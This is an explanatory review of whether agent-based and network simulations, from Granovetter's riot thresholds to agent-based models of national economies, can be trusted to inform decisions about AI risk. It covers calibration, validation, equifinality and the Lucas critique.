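# Can agent-based and network models be trusted to inform decisions about AI risk?

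## What are agent-based and network models, and why apply them to AI risk?

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many agents follow rules and interact, and the researcher observes the overall pattern that results. The agents can represent people, firms, banks, states or pieces of software. Each has a few attributes, such as income or tolerance for risk, and a rule for deciding what to do next based on what it observes. The program updates the agents step by step until nothing changes or it reaches a time limit. Most of these models include some randomness, so researchers run them many times with different random numbers and report how often each outcome occurred. An outcome such as a crash or an epidemic arises from the agents' interactions and is not written into the program.

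A network model represents things joined by links along which failures, information or behaviour spread. Its most important feature is the pattern of those links, such as which banks have lent to which others, or which AI systems act on messages from which others. Modellers often place agents on a network, so agent-based and network models overlap. Both differ from models that track only totals, such as the one behind *Limits to Growth*, a report from the early 1970s. That model used linked equations to compute world population, food supply and pollution, without representing individual farmers or factories.

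Social scientists took up simulation almost as soon as they had computers. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, date the first doctoral thesis in social science that relied on simulation to about five years after ENIAC, the first programmable computer, began operating just after the Second World War. The most common reason these early researchers gave was that a computer allowed experiments nobody could run on real people. Some also valued the way programming exposed gaps that could go unnoticed in a written theory, since a program with a missing step does not run. Others wanted forecasts. Ithiel de Sola Pool and a colleague simulated American presidential elections and built Crisiscom, a system to support decisions in international conflicts.

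Some researchers now want to use such models to study AI risk, the possibility that artificial intelligence causes large-scale harm, and to test policies for reducing it. A very small model makes this proposal easier to judge.

### A riot with one hundred people

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before he or she joins. The chance of arrest falls as the riot grows, so people have different thresholds depending on what they would gain from rioting and lose if arrested. Suppose the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

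If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins in, because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting first. The riot ends with one participant, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

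Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) the share rioting at time t. Everyone whose threshold has been reached riots at the next step, so r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops at a level where F(r) = r. The whole crowd therefore joins only if, at every level L from 0 to 99, more than L people have a threshold of L or less. The original crowd meets this condition by exactly one person at every level, but the altered crowd fails it at L = 1.

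The method is appealing because the two crowds would look practically identical in a survey of attitudes, and telling them apart requires a model of how people affect one another. The example also shows how fragile such results can be, and the fragility does not depend on a perfectly even spread of thresholds. Granovetter also gave the crowd a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25 and varied only its width. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the final number of rioters increased gradually to about six, but just beyond that point it jumped to nearly 100. He could find no obvious sociological reason for the jump. In another variant, he drew crowds of 100 at random from a city with the even spread of thresholds, and slightly over half of the crowds ended with one rioter or none.

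Links between people also affect the outcome. Granovetter modelled them by counting friends double. Someone with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 of 100 people rioting would normally stay out. But if 20 of the 100 are friends and 15 of those have joined, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and this person joins. When a collaborator simulated many random patterns of friendship, the most common result for the crowd in which everyone had rioted was a single rioter. The altered crowd, which had produced one rioter before, stayed close to that and rarely went past five or ten. Giangiacomo Bravo has since rebuilt the model in *Granovetter's threshold model of collective behaviour* with each person as a node in a network, so that a user can run the same riot on different patterns of connection.

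Some of this fragility may come from the model rather than from crowds. In Granovetter's model, a person with threshold 2 never joins when there is one rioter and always joins when there are two. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced that rule with a probability. When L per cent of the crowd is active, a person with threshold T joins with probability 1/(1 + e^(m(T−L))), where a smaller m means more randomness. People can also drop out again. At m = 0.2, each of the two people waiting for a second rioter has about a 45% chance of joining at any given step, so the gap that stopped the riot no longer stops it for long.

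Counterintuitively, they found that adding a little randomness to each person's decisions can make a crowd more predictable. They simulated crowds of 100 at Granovetter's critical point, where the average threshold is 25 and the standard deviation is 12.2. Under the exact rule, about a quarter of the riots drew in nearly everybody and the rest failed, so the average outcome was useless for predicting any particular crowd. With the added randomness, every crowd reached full participation, nearly all of them within 25 steps. But groups of ten stayed almost as unpredictable as before, and outcomes became uncertain for some crowds that had been too reluctant to start at all under the exact rule. Neither paper's simulations involved real riots, so the comparison is evidence only about the model. It shows that a change many modellers would treat as a detail removed one of the model's best-known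 results over much of the range where Granovetter had found it.

### The vocabulary of testing a model

Several terms that sound alike mean different things, and the riot is a convenient place to pin them down.

Verification is checking that a program does what its programmers intended. If a programmer types "more than" where Granovetter's rule requires "at least", the person with threshold 0 waits for somebody else to begin, and nobody riots when all 100 people should. With 100 people, anyone can work out the right answer by hand and spot the error. Granovetter's group did a similar check when they compared their friendship simulations with the partial results they could derive on paper, and found the two close. For a simulation of a whole society, there are few such answers to check against.

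Calibration is choosing a model's parameters so that its output matches known data. For example, if 60 people rioted last Saturday, the modeller picks thresholds that produce 60 rioters. Validation is checking that a model represents its target well enough for a stated purpose, especially on data not used in calibration. Correctly predicting the number of rioters next Saturday would be some evidence that the model is valid, but reproducing last Saturday's 60 is not, because the modeller chose the thresholds to get that number. An out-of-sample test compares the model's output with data that played no part in building or calibrating it.

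Granovetter reports a test of the threshold model from David Dozier's 1977 dissertation. Dozier had data on 23 Korean villages giving the month in which each woman first adopted family planning, if she did, between 1964 and 1973. He used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on her characteristics, and then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model did worse than ordinary regression when his equations explained less than half of the variation in thresholds. When they explained slightly more than half, it did far better, and many of its predictions were close to perfect. But Granovetter warns that some of the characteristics in the equations could not have been measured before the period the data cover. The equations therefore used information a real forecaster would have lacked, which makes the result much less impressive.

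Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs or design choices change. Moving one threshold from 1 to 2 is a minimal sensitivity analysis. Macy and Evtushenko carried out a larger one by varying the form of the rule itself.

A forecast states what will happen, for example that more than 80 people will riot on Saturday, and can be scored afterwards. A scenario projection states what would happen if certain assumptions held, for example that everyone will riot if thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99 and nobody leaves. If Saturday is quiet, the forecast was wrong, but the projection is not refuted, since the real thresholds may have been different. The same model run can be used for either, so someone who sees only the result of 100 rioters cannot tell whether it is a forecast or a projection.

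### Why AI risk seems to call for such models

One reason to simulate societies is that some harms may have no single actor to blame. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence over its own institutions in small steps, without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or a machine revolt. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without people. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so an economy that neglected human wants would have trouble functioning. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Once AI systems do that work more cheaply, institutions no longer depend on people and are under much less pressure to look after them.

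In this scenario every participant can behave sensibly. A firm hands decisions to AI because its rivals have, and a ministry does so to save money. Each AI system can do exactly what its operator asked while society as a whole drifts away from what people want, so testing the systems one at a time would miss the problem. Kulveit and colleagues also expect drift in one part of society to worsen drift in others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying against limits to it. If the state makes up for lost wages with generous payments, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The researchers ask where the tipping points lie beyond which human influence is critically compromised. They call for research into "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping human values and agency in systems made up of many people and machines, and suggest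 drawing on complexity science, among other fields.

Automation could spread like the riot if each firm keeps people in charge as long as enough of its competitors do. Each firm would then have a threshold, and the average manager's view of automation would be a poor guide to where the industry ends up. But Granovetter suggested measuring thresholds by noting the order in which people adopted something, which works only after they have adopted it.

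Critics also dispute the mechanism. Some expect people to have every incentive to fix the problem as it appears. Others expect property rights to hold, so that human owners keep their influence even if human workers do not. Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's main authors, doubts that these rights will hold, and complains that many existing attempts at modelling assume them. A simulation would be hard pressed to settle this disagreement, because its result would depend on what the modeller assumes about property rights. Simulated humans keep their wealth if the rules make property secure, but may lose it if the rules let ownership erode.

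### Two proposals

Douglas himself favours trying. His May 2025 list of projects for others to take up, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, includes "Simulating entire civilizations". He notes that researchers can now run experiments in which hundreds of AI agents interact. He wants to know how far ideas spread among such agents, which ideas the interaction favours, and whether groups of AI systems can escape a bad but stable arrangement. He also asks for software that would make these experiments very easy to run. He thinks this work might eventually give an empirical understanding of how civilisations behave, which he regards as close to a precondition for things going well after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever people can).

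Douglas's entry is a few paragraphs long, and he doesn't promise forecasts in it. He suggests that much of the useful work may be finding out which experiments are worth doing. His two reasons for interest need different evidence. When the agents are AI systems and the question is how AI systems behave together, the experiment includes examples of what is being studied, though in an artificial setting. But researchers who use agents to stand in for people have to show that the agents behave like people.

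Explore Policy is a more ambitious scheme, which Jonas Kgomo, Echo Huang and colleagues describe in *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society* as a "policy simulation sandbox". They object that a figure such as a 1.6% risk of catastrophe doesn't show officials which conditions would cause the catastrophe or how to prevent them. They propose building a population of language-model agents instead. These are simulated people, each based on an interview with a real person, whose choices are written by a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots). Officials could then introduce a universal basic income or a new corporate tax and see who adapts, who resists and what follows years later. They could also name an outcome, such as an AI takeover, and have the software search for paths that lead to it. The team discusses time horizons of up to 30 years, but its planned prototype is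 a town of 200 to 400 agents, simulated over several years and checked against historical episodes.

Kgomo and colleagues offer less evidence than their ambitions require. They cite the "Corrupted Blood" incident of 2005, when a programming error let a disease spread through the online game *World of Warcraft* and players variously rushed to heal others, kept away or infected people on purpose. They conclude that the incident leaves comprehensive simulation of AI's effects "empirically validated". The behaviour of these real players is a good reason to distrust epidemic equations that leave behaviour out, but it doesn't indicate whether artificial agents would act the same way. To illustrate what the tool could deliver, the post follows two imaginary societies of 5,000 people as AI arrives. In years three to five the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, falls by 0.05 in the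 more equal society and rises by 0.12 in the other, and the post describes the paths as locked in by year three. The team notes above the examples that they do not come from real simulations, and lists among the risks of its own project that people might mistake a compelling story for a prediction.

One doubt about these proposals is whether the models predict anything. In the riot example, changing one of the 100 thresholds cut the number of participants from 100 to one. A simulated society involves far more choices than that, and nobody can observe most of them in advance.

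The other is whether the models help anyone decide, which they might do without making predictions. Imagine a police chief who has Granovetter's model but doesn't know the crowd's thresholds. She cannot use it to tell whether one person or 100 will riot on Saturday. She might still conclude that she should keep the few instigators away, since no riot starts without them. The model would then be decision-relevant, meaning that it could change which action a well-informed person would choose. Analysts who work on deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities, look for this sort of advice. But the advice depends on the model's exact rule. In Macy and Evtushenko's version, a large and willing crowd produces its own instigators by chance, so keeping the known ones at home would achieve little. The chief would have to know which version describes her crowd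 before acting on either one.

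## Why does fitting past data not show that a model can predict?

Very different models can often reproduce the same past data, but they may predict different outcomes once somebody intervenes. The police chief could therefore keep the version of the riot model that reproduces records of past riots, much as modellers do when they calibrate a simulation, and still not know which version describes her crowd.

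### How modellers calibrate a simulation

Modellers can take some parameters directly from data. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) gives the example of using housing data to find how far sellers cut the asking price of a flat that has been unsold for two months. But modellers cannot observe many other parameters, such as how strongly people imitate their colleagues, so they infer them by trial and error.

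Suppose 10% of a country's workers use some AI tool in the first year, 19% in the second and 34.4% in the third. A modeller thinks the tool spreads by imitation, so they assume that the share of workers who use it, x, grows each year by b·x·(1−x). Here 1−x is the share who don't use it yet. Each of them takes it up that year with probability b·x, which rises with the number of users they might copy. The unknown parameter b measures the strength of imitation.

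The modeller begins by choosing summary statistics, which are numbers that anyone can compute from both the real data and the simulation. Here the shares in years two and three will do. The next step is to run the model with a trial value. With b = 0.8, the simulated shares are 17.2% and 28.6%, which are both too low. The modeller then measures the distance between simulation and data, changes b and tries again, looking for the parameters θ that minimise

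(m_data − m_sim(θ))ᵀ W (m_data − m_sim(θ)).

In this formula, θ stands for all the unknown parameters, here only b. The column m_data holds the summary statistics from the real data, and m_sim(θ) holds the same statistics from the simulation, averaged over many runs if the model involves chance. The raised T turns the column of differences into a row, so the product is a single number. W is a square table of weights that sets how much each mismatch counts. With ones on the diagonal of W and zeros elsewhere, the formula adds up the squared differences. The sum is about 37 for b = 0.8, about 10 for b = 1.1 and zero for b = 1, so the modeller chooses b = 1.

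Economists call this the simulated method of moments, where "moments" are the summary statistics. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona regard weighting each statistic by the inverse of its uncertainty as the most principled choice for W, although many modellers weight them all equally. If the survey is accurate to about one percentage point in year two and about three in year three, a miss in year three should count one-ninth as much as an equal miss in year two. With those weights, the distance for b = 0.8 falls from 37 to about 7. Larger models have dozens of parameters and no formula linking them to the output, so one calibration can take thousands of runs. Modellers often train a fast statistical approximation of the simulation to help them choose which parameter values to try.

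Approximate Bayesian computation is another common method, which ecologists took up before economists did. The modeller draws values for each parameter at random from a plausible range, runs the simulation with each draw, and discards draws whose output is too far from the data. The spread of the remaining values shows how much uncertainty is left. In the adoption example, drawing b between 0 and 2 and accepting a miss of up to two percentage points in each year leaves values from about 0.93 to 1.07.

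That narrow range shows how precisely the data determine b if workers imitate each other, but it is not evidence that they do. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona distinguish estimation, which seeks the correct value of a parameter, from calibration, which seeks a value that makes the model match the data, whether or not the value is correct. A better algorithm doesn't turn calibration into estimation. They report that a comparison of calibration methods across 41 models found none that was clearly best, and they consider the choice of summary statistics more important than the choice of method, because it strongly affects which parameters the data can determine.

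### Two explanations for the same numbers

Suppose another modeller thinks workers ignore one another and buy the tool when it becomes cheap enough. In this price model, 10% of the remaining non-users adopt it after the first year, and 19% of those still without it adopt it after the second, because the price has fallen. The shares of workers using the tool are 10%, 19% and 34.4%, exactly as in the imitation model.

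A government that wants to slow the spread of the tool then considers halving contact between users and non-users. In the imitation model, this cuts b from 1 to 0.5. In the price model, it has no effect. A model in which each mechanism contributes half of a worker's chance of adopting also fits the original data exactly and gives a result between the two.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
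| Observed, and all three models without the policy | 10% | 19% | 34.4% |
| Imitation model, contact halved | 10% | 14.5% | 20.7% |
| Half-and-half model, contact halved | 10% | 16.8% | 28.1% |
| Price model, contact halved | 10% | 19% | 34.4% |

The government learns from these data only that its measure would lower adoption in year three by between zero and 13.7 percentage points. Measurement error isn't the cause, since every model here fits perfectly. More years of the same data wouldn't help either, because a modeller can match any curve that imitation produces by assuming the price fell at the right speed. Modellers use the term equifinality when different mechanisms or parameter values reproduce the same data equally well.

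The imitation model matches two yearly changes with one parameter, while the price model uses a separate number for each. That is a fair reason to lean towards imitation, but it rests on a preference for simplicity, and many real processes have two causes. Records of what the tool cost would be far more useful, because the second modeller could no longer choose the price effect freely.

Ecologists have encountered this problem with the population cycles of small mammals such as voles. *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model*, a paper on a field vole simulation, describes these cycles as a striking pattern that usually contains too little information to identify the mechanism behind it.

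### Why knowing who is friends with whom may not be enough

Even if the government knew which workers were friends, it could not in general tell whether friends influence each other by checking whether people adopt the tool soon after their friends do. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved this in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, and they illustrate the reason with the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?

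Suppose Joey jumps off a bridge, and then his friend Ian jumps. Joey may have inspired Ian. Or the two may have become friends through a love of roller coasters, which came from the same taste for thrills that later led them both to jump. Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to form ties homophily. Stopping Joey also tends to stop Ian if Ian is following Joey's example, but it makes no difference to Ian if the friends merely share a taste for thrills.

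In the proof, Joey's jump is evidence that he likes thrills. Because thrill-seekers befriend one another, it is also evidence that his friend Ian likes thrills, which makes it more likely that Ian will jump. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's future behaviour even if neither influences the other. Controlling for Ian's own past behaviour doesn't remove this link, and controlling for other characteristics removes it only if they capture the taste for thrills. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a careful study of how an online service spread among users of an instant-messaging system. The researchers compared people who were alike on 46 recorded characteristics, but an unrecorded trait could still account for part of the apparent contagion.

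The error can also go the other way. In one of their simulations, people belonged to one of two social types, befriended mostly their own type, and copied their friends' choice between two colours. Type had no effect on taste, but over time it came to predict colour, and during a single run the association reversed and then reversed back. A researcher who saw the data while one type mostly chose red could have given a plausible but wrong explanation of why that type prefers red.

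Shalizi and Thomas's result concerns observational data. An experiment can separate imitation from hidden similarity. For example, a firm that gave the tool to randomly chosen employees and watched their friends would learn something about imitation. Shalizi and Thomas also suggest that researchers could place limits on how much of a pattern hidden similarity could produce, or compare the data with a "neutral" model that leaves out the disputed mechanism. Otherwise, researchers have to assume that no important trait went unrecorded, and their conclusion depends on that assumption. A network simulation can therefore represent every friendship correctly and still misrepresent why behaviour spreads.

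### When the policy changes the behaviour

Even a model with the right mechanism can fail, because people may change their behaviour in response to a policy. Robert Lucas made this objection in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) to the large statistical models that governments used to manage their economies. Economists had estimated from past data how people spend, invest and set prices, then simulated new policies as if those habits would stay the same. But the habits depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy can change them.

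Lucas worked through the example of an investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new machinery. Existing estimates of its effect assumed that firms would expect the credit to be permanent. But governments often want a temporary credit, to get firms to bring purchases forward during a recession.

A temporary credit has a much larger effect than a permanent one. Let r be the yearly cost of capital and δ the share of a machine's value that wears out each year. A permanent credit makes machines cheaper now and in every later year, so a firm has no reason to hurry, and the effect on the stock of machinery it wants is proportional to r + δ. If the credit is offered often but always briefly, a firm has good reason to buy while it is available and wait when it isn't, and the effect of switching it on is proportional to 2 + r − δ. With r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15, the temporary credit has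 about seven times the effect. Lucas thought it more realistic to assume that the credit stays off for five years on average and then on for one, which gives a ratio of about 4.5. He acknowledged that his figures assume firms adjust fully within a year and that slower adjustment would probably lower the ratio somewhat.

His inflation example is a stronger reason not to be reassured by a good fit. Suppose sellers cannot tell at first whether a higher price reflects demand for their own goods or a general rise in prices, so they produce more when inflation is higher than they expected. As long as average inflation stays steady, the data show a dependable link between inflation and output, and adding further past inflation rates to the equation doesn't improve the fit. A government that relied on this link and raised inflation permanently would gain no output, because sellers would come to expect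 the higher rate.

Lucas accepted that such models made good short-term forecasts, but concluded that using them to compare policies was invalid, however well they forecast or fitted the past. A model can therefore pass an out-of-sample test while policy stays the same and still mislead officials about the effects of changing it.

We need evidence to tell how much behaviour shifts in a particular case. Keynesian economists doubted that such shifts explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, and tried to test this. In the adoption example, suppose the imitation model is correct, and workers who see less of their colleagues make up half of the lost contact by asking around online. Then b falls to 0.75 instead of 0.5, and adoption in year three is 27.2% instead of 20.7%. Data from the years before the policy cannot show how hard people would try to get around it.

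Agent-based models can have this problem too. If a programmer writes a fixed rule that fits how firms behaved under one tax system, the simulated firms will follow it under any other. The programmer can let agents learn, but then has to specify how they learn, and needs evidence for that too. Lucas thought economists could still forecast the response to a policy if it was a clear rule that people understood, because economists could then work out what people would expect.

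### Why nobody can prove such a model true

In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued more generally against treating a good fit as proof. They had in mind models of groundwater and chemistry that officials were using to judge the safety of nuclear waste sites. They used "verification" to mean showing that a model is true, which is much more than the usual check for programming errors.

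They argued that such a demonstration is possible only in a closed system, such as a proof in mathematics, where nothing outside the stated terms can affect the result. Groundwater is an open system. Modellers know the rock only from scattered measurements, they average over detail too fine to represent, and they rely on extra assumptions that may not hold at a new site. If the output disagrees with the data, something is wrong, but it may be impossible to tell which assumption is at fault. If the output agrees, the model may still be wrong, since another model could have produced the same numbers or two errors could have cancelled out. It is therefore a logical fallacy to conclude that a model is true because the data match its output.

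Oreskes and colleagues also criticised a safeguard that resembles an out-of-sample test. Some hydrologists split their data in two, adjusted the model to the first part and compared it with the second. The model usually fitted the second part poorly, so they adjusted it again until it fitted both, which turned the second part into calibration data too. Oreskes and colleagues called this "forced empirical adequacy", meaning that the model agrees with observations because modellers keep adjusting it until it does. They added that even a model that genuinely matches past data may contain small errors that don't show over a few decades of records but grow large over the lifetime of a waste site.

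They thought that the same was no doubt true of many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models. The argument is correct, but by itself it is not much help in choosing between models, because, as they say themselves, nobody can prove any scientific hypothesis in this sense. Ecologists drew different lessons from such arguments. Rykiel (1996) found that some called validation essential, some called it impossible, and some held that a model can only be shown to be wrong. For someone who has to make a decision, the 1994 paper's more useful claim is that confirmation comes in degrees, and that a model is better confirmed when it agrees with more observations of more different kinds.

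### Many parameters and a few broad patterns

By that standard, much of the evidence for agent-based models is weak. Modellers of financial markets, for instance, often try to reproduce "stylised facts", broad regularities that appear in most markets, such as very large price changes happening more often than a bell curve would allow and turbulent days tending to follow one another. Reproducing these patterns with simulated traders is an achievement, because many older theories had to assume them. But many different causal structures can generate them, as Choi and Choi (2026) point out in their review, *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*.

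Extra parameters weaken the test further, since each one gives the modeller another way to make the output fit. They also make the parameters' values harder to determine. Suppose the imitation model splits b into the number of contacts a worker has each year and the chance that any one contact with a user leads to adoption. Ten contacts with a 10% chance give b = 1, and so do 20 contacts with a 5% chance. The adoption figures cannot show which is right. Yet limiting everyone to ten contacts would have no effect in the first case and would halve imitation in the second. Steinbacher, Raddant and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior*, warn that when a model has many parameters, some may hardly affect the statistics that modellers use for calibration. Those parameters can take almost any value without spoiling the fit, but they may matter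 more under a new policy.

Choi and Choi say that the literature has long confused calibration with validation, typically by calling a model validated because it reproduces patterns that went into building it. They propose a ladder of evidence. On the lowest rung, a model reproduces the general shape of the known facts, which counts as weak validation only if the modeller didn't tune the model to those facts. On the next, it matches the distributions in the data numerically after calibration. On the highest, it predicts data that the modeller held back, or reproduces facts that the modeller wasn't trying to match. They write that many published models have reached one of the lower rungs but haven't been tested on the highest, though the field is gradually closing this gap.

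### How a model can fail

Past data can still help test a model. A model may match one pattern by accident, but it is much less likely to match ten at once that way, especially if they concern different things. Ecologists use this idea in a method called pattern-oriented modelling. The modeller collects patterns at several levels, such as the behaviour of single animals, the structure of groups and the size of the whole population, and rejects every version of the model that cannot reproduce them together. For the voles, modellers would ask whether a mechanism also explains how the cycles change with weather, latitude and the kinds of predator, and how the animals behave when crowded. *Three questions to ask before using model outputs for decision support* (2020) compares each pattern to a filter that removes unsuitable parameter values and processes. It also says modellers should show that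 wrong assumptions lead to a poor match, because a pattern that every version reproduces cannot rule any of them out.

*Temporal plasticity in habitat selection criteria explains patterns of animal dispersal* is a worked example of the method. The researchers drew nine patterns from their radio-tracking records of animals that people had moved to a new area. They compared the simulation with a numerical estimate for seven of these patterns. For the other two, the ratios between males and females in journey distance and duration, each version of the model could only pass or fail. They used all nine patterns together to choose the rules and parameter values. Matching nine patterns is a much harder test than matching an average distance, but because the patterns were used to select the model, it would still need a test on something else by Choi and Choi's standard. *Beyond Corroboration* (2015)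 recommends looking for unexpected patterns in a simulation, which researchers can then look for in the real system.

The same approach could decide between the explanations for the spread of the AI tool. Suppose the maker freezes the price after the third year. If workers imitate each other, adoption should reach 57% in year four. If only the price matters, the share of non-users who adopt should stay at 19%, and adoption should reach about 47%. The half-and-half model predicts 52%. If the modellers write these numbers down in advance and 47% of workers then use the tool, the imitation model with b = 1 has failed, and it could be kept only by adding a new assumption. The modellers could also test whether adoption clusters in teams that work closely together, although hidden similarity between colleagues could produce the same pattern.

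This works only because the price stopped falling, which made the explanations give different numbers. A test is informative when rival models predict different results, and they may not do so for held-back data from an ordinary year. The same reasoning applies to Lucas's objection, since a model can match ten patterns recorded under one policy even if its agents would react wrongly to another. The closest thing to a direct test is to calibrate the model on the years before a past policy change and check whether the simulation reproduces what people did next. Choi and Choi recommend this wherever a precedent exists, and they also ask that a policy conclusion stay reasonably stable when the modeller changes assumptions about behaviour.

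Modellers do not routinely run even the simpler tests. Choi and Choi sorted six studies, chosen as illustrations, by the evidence behind them. Only one, of a macroeconomic model, included an out-of-sample test, and the model's forecasts were about as accurate as those of standard economic models. Two that evaluated policies, one on China's carbon market and one on rules for disclosing companies' environmental and social records, did not include one.

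## How have agent-based models fared in economics?

Agent-based models can be tested unusually clearly in economics, because governments publish quarterly figures that anyone can compare with a forecast. For decades few modellers made such comparisons, and most economists largely ignored the method. Recently, several teams have simulated whole national economies and compared their forecasts with those of standard models.

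### Why most economists stayed away

Central banks rely heavily on dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. In a typical DSGE model, households and firms choose whatever is best for them given what they expect, and their expectations are correct apart from shocks that nobody could foresee. Real people don't behave like this, but the assumption leaves the modeller few choices about behaviour. Without it, simulated households might copy their neighbours, spend a fixed share of their income or repeat what they did last year, and the method gives no way to choose among these rules. In 1980 the economist Christopher Sims called this the "wilderness of bounded rationality", meaning decisions made with limited information and simple rules of thumb. Critics add that so much freedom makes equifinality, where different models fit the same data equally well, a severe problem.

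In *Quantitative agent-based models*, Farmer (2025), a leading advocate of the method, describes a small model of financial crashes that shows how much can depend on one rule. Two investors trade a single asset. A fund buys when the price is below its estimate of the asset's value and sells when the price is above it. A bank buys with borrowed money and follows the Basel II banking rules, under which it borrows more when prices have been calm. After a crash prices settle, so the bank borrows and buys more, and the price climbs. Eventually the bank owes so much that a small fall in the price forces it to sell, which lowers the price further, and the market crashes again without any outside shock. If the bank judges calm by the past two years of prices, as the industry usually does, the cycle takes about ten years, roughly as long as the build-up to the 2008 financial crisis.

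When Farmer and a co-author presented this model at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, a discussant pointed out that the crashes would never occur if the bank had rational expectations. Farmer agreed, and asked whether anyone thought typical investors had understood what was about to happen in 2008. The crashes follow from the rule, so trusting the model requires evidence that banks obey it. That evidence is fairly strong because regulators wrote the rule down, but most behaviour in a simulated society has no written rule to draw on.

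Economists also complain that they cannot trace a simulation's results to their causes. *Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics*, a March 2022 post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, makes this complaint. The writer, an economist who has used such models to study religion, recalls refereeing at least 100 agent-based papers in five years and learning nothing from any of them. Many described their output at length and their rules hardly at all, so a referee had to read the code or trust the results. Large models such as the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market, which tried to reproduce many features of real markets at once, were a particular problem. A modeller who makes more choices than anyone can test cannot tell which of them produced the result.

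Axtell and Farmer, who defend the method, describe its logic similarly in their review, *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*. They treat each run as a small theorem that if agents start in certain states and follow certain rules, a certain outcome follows. The theorem does not show whether real people follow those rules.

Modellers could have eased these doubts by testing their models against a particular economy. But according to *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023), most early models described hypothetical economies, often with an arbitrary number of agents and a unit of time that might not correspond to a month or a year. Modellers usually judged them by whether they reproduced stylised facts, such as booms and busts or a few very large firms among many small ones. Poledna and colleagues consider this a weak test, for the reasons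 Choi and Choi give about financial markets.

The blog post mostly blames other causes. Cheaper computing made large simulations possible, but it also made data easier to get, and economists turned from building theories to measuring the effects of real events. Agent-based models were poorly suited to that work because they rarely give a single clear prediction. Economics also had less to gain from simulation than anthropology or sociology did, because it already had plenty of formal theory. Advocates meanwhile wrote a lot about the method's promise but produced fewer useful models, and the software was so easy to learn that weak papers crowded out good ones. The writer calls the post "largely off the cuff", admits to not having kept up with the field, and suspects that journals sent the better papers to other referees. The post is therefore good evidence of why economists lost patience,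 but much weaker evidence of what the method can do. It also appeared several months before Poledna and colleagues published their forecasts.

### Farmer's case for the method

Farmer reviews mostly his own work, and he co-founded a company that builds agent-based models, so he writes as an advocate. But he is frank about the drawbacks.

Farmer's main argument is that agent-based models can handle complicated situations that standard models cannot. No computer can find the best decision for each of thousands of different households when each takes account of all the others. Farmer adds that if a computer cannot do this, nobody should assume that people do. He thinks rational expectations suit noughts and crosses, where children soon work out the best strategy, but not chess. Agents that follow simple rules do not have to find the best decision, so a laptop can simulate millions of them.

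Farmer also has an answer to the complaint about parameters. There have been only about 300 quarters of economic data since the Second World War, and most quarters look alike. One of his students found that the standard series would compress to about 500 bytes. Yet the DSGE models that central banks use have 40 or 50 free parameters. An agent-based modeller can instead set parameters from records of individual households and firms, which are far more plentiful. This seems to be Farmer's best argument, because measured parameters give the modeller no extra freedom to fit past data.

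He accepts that agent-based models have disadvantages. The agents' rules are ad hoc, and modellers have so far made little careful use of behavioural economics. Realistic models also take a great deal of labour. Thirteen people wrote the paper on his housing model, and academic economics isn't organised to reward work in such large teams. He grants that fixed rules may fail when policy changes, as Lucas warned. He proposes training the agents with a learning algorithm under the old policy and again under the new one, although he accepts that it is unsettled which algorithm to use.

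Farmer writes that mainstream economists have fiercely resisted agent-based models. He says American economics departments employ almost no agent-based modellers, and that publishing such work in the top journals is virtually impossible. An exception was his review with Axtell, which an editor of the *Journal of Economic Literature* invited. Economists want to see better forecasts before they invest in the method, but the modellers say they need large teams and budgets to produce them. Axtell and Farmer present the method as mainly a complement to conventional models, and say that where the two compete, the choice should be based on evidence.

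### Simulating Austria one person at a time

Some of that evidence comes from Poledna and colleagues' model of Austria. It simulates about 8.9 million people and 611,000 firms in 62 industries, one for each real person and firm.

In each simulated quarter, firms first estimate growth and inflation, set their prices and decide how much to produce. They then seek loans and workers, and turn materials into goods in fixed proportions. Households, other firms and the government look for sellers at random, although larger firms and those with lower prices attract more buyers. A firm that cannot sell its stock produces less the next quarter and lays off workers. Those workers spend less, so other firms lose sales too. When a firm owes more than it owns, it goes bankrupt, and the bank that lent to it may have to lend less.

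The team took most of the parameters from official statistics. The census gives the number of people in and out of work, and business records give the number of firms in each industry. Input–output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, show how much of each material an industry needs. Tax revenues give average tax rates. The model taxes everybody's income at 21%, for example, although Austria taxes higher incomes more heavily. The law sets unemployment benefit at 55% of net pay. Other values are rougher, such as the number of public bodies, which the team set at a quarter of the number of firms because government consumption is roughly a quarter of the economy.

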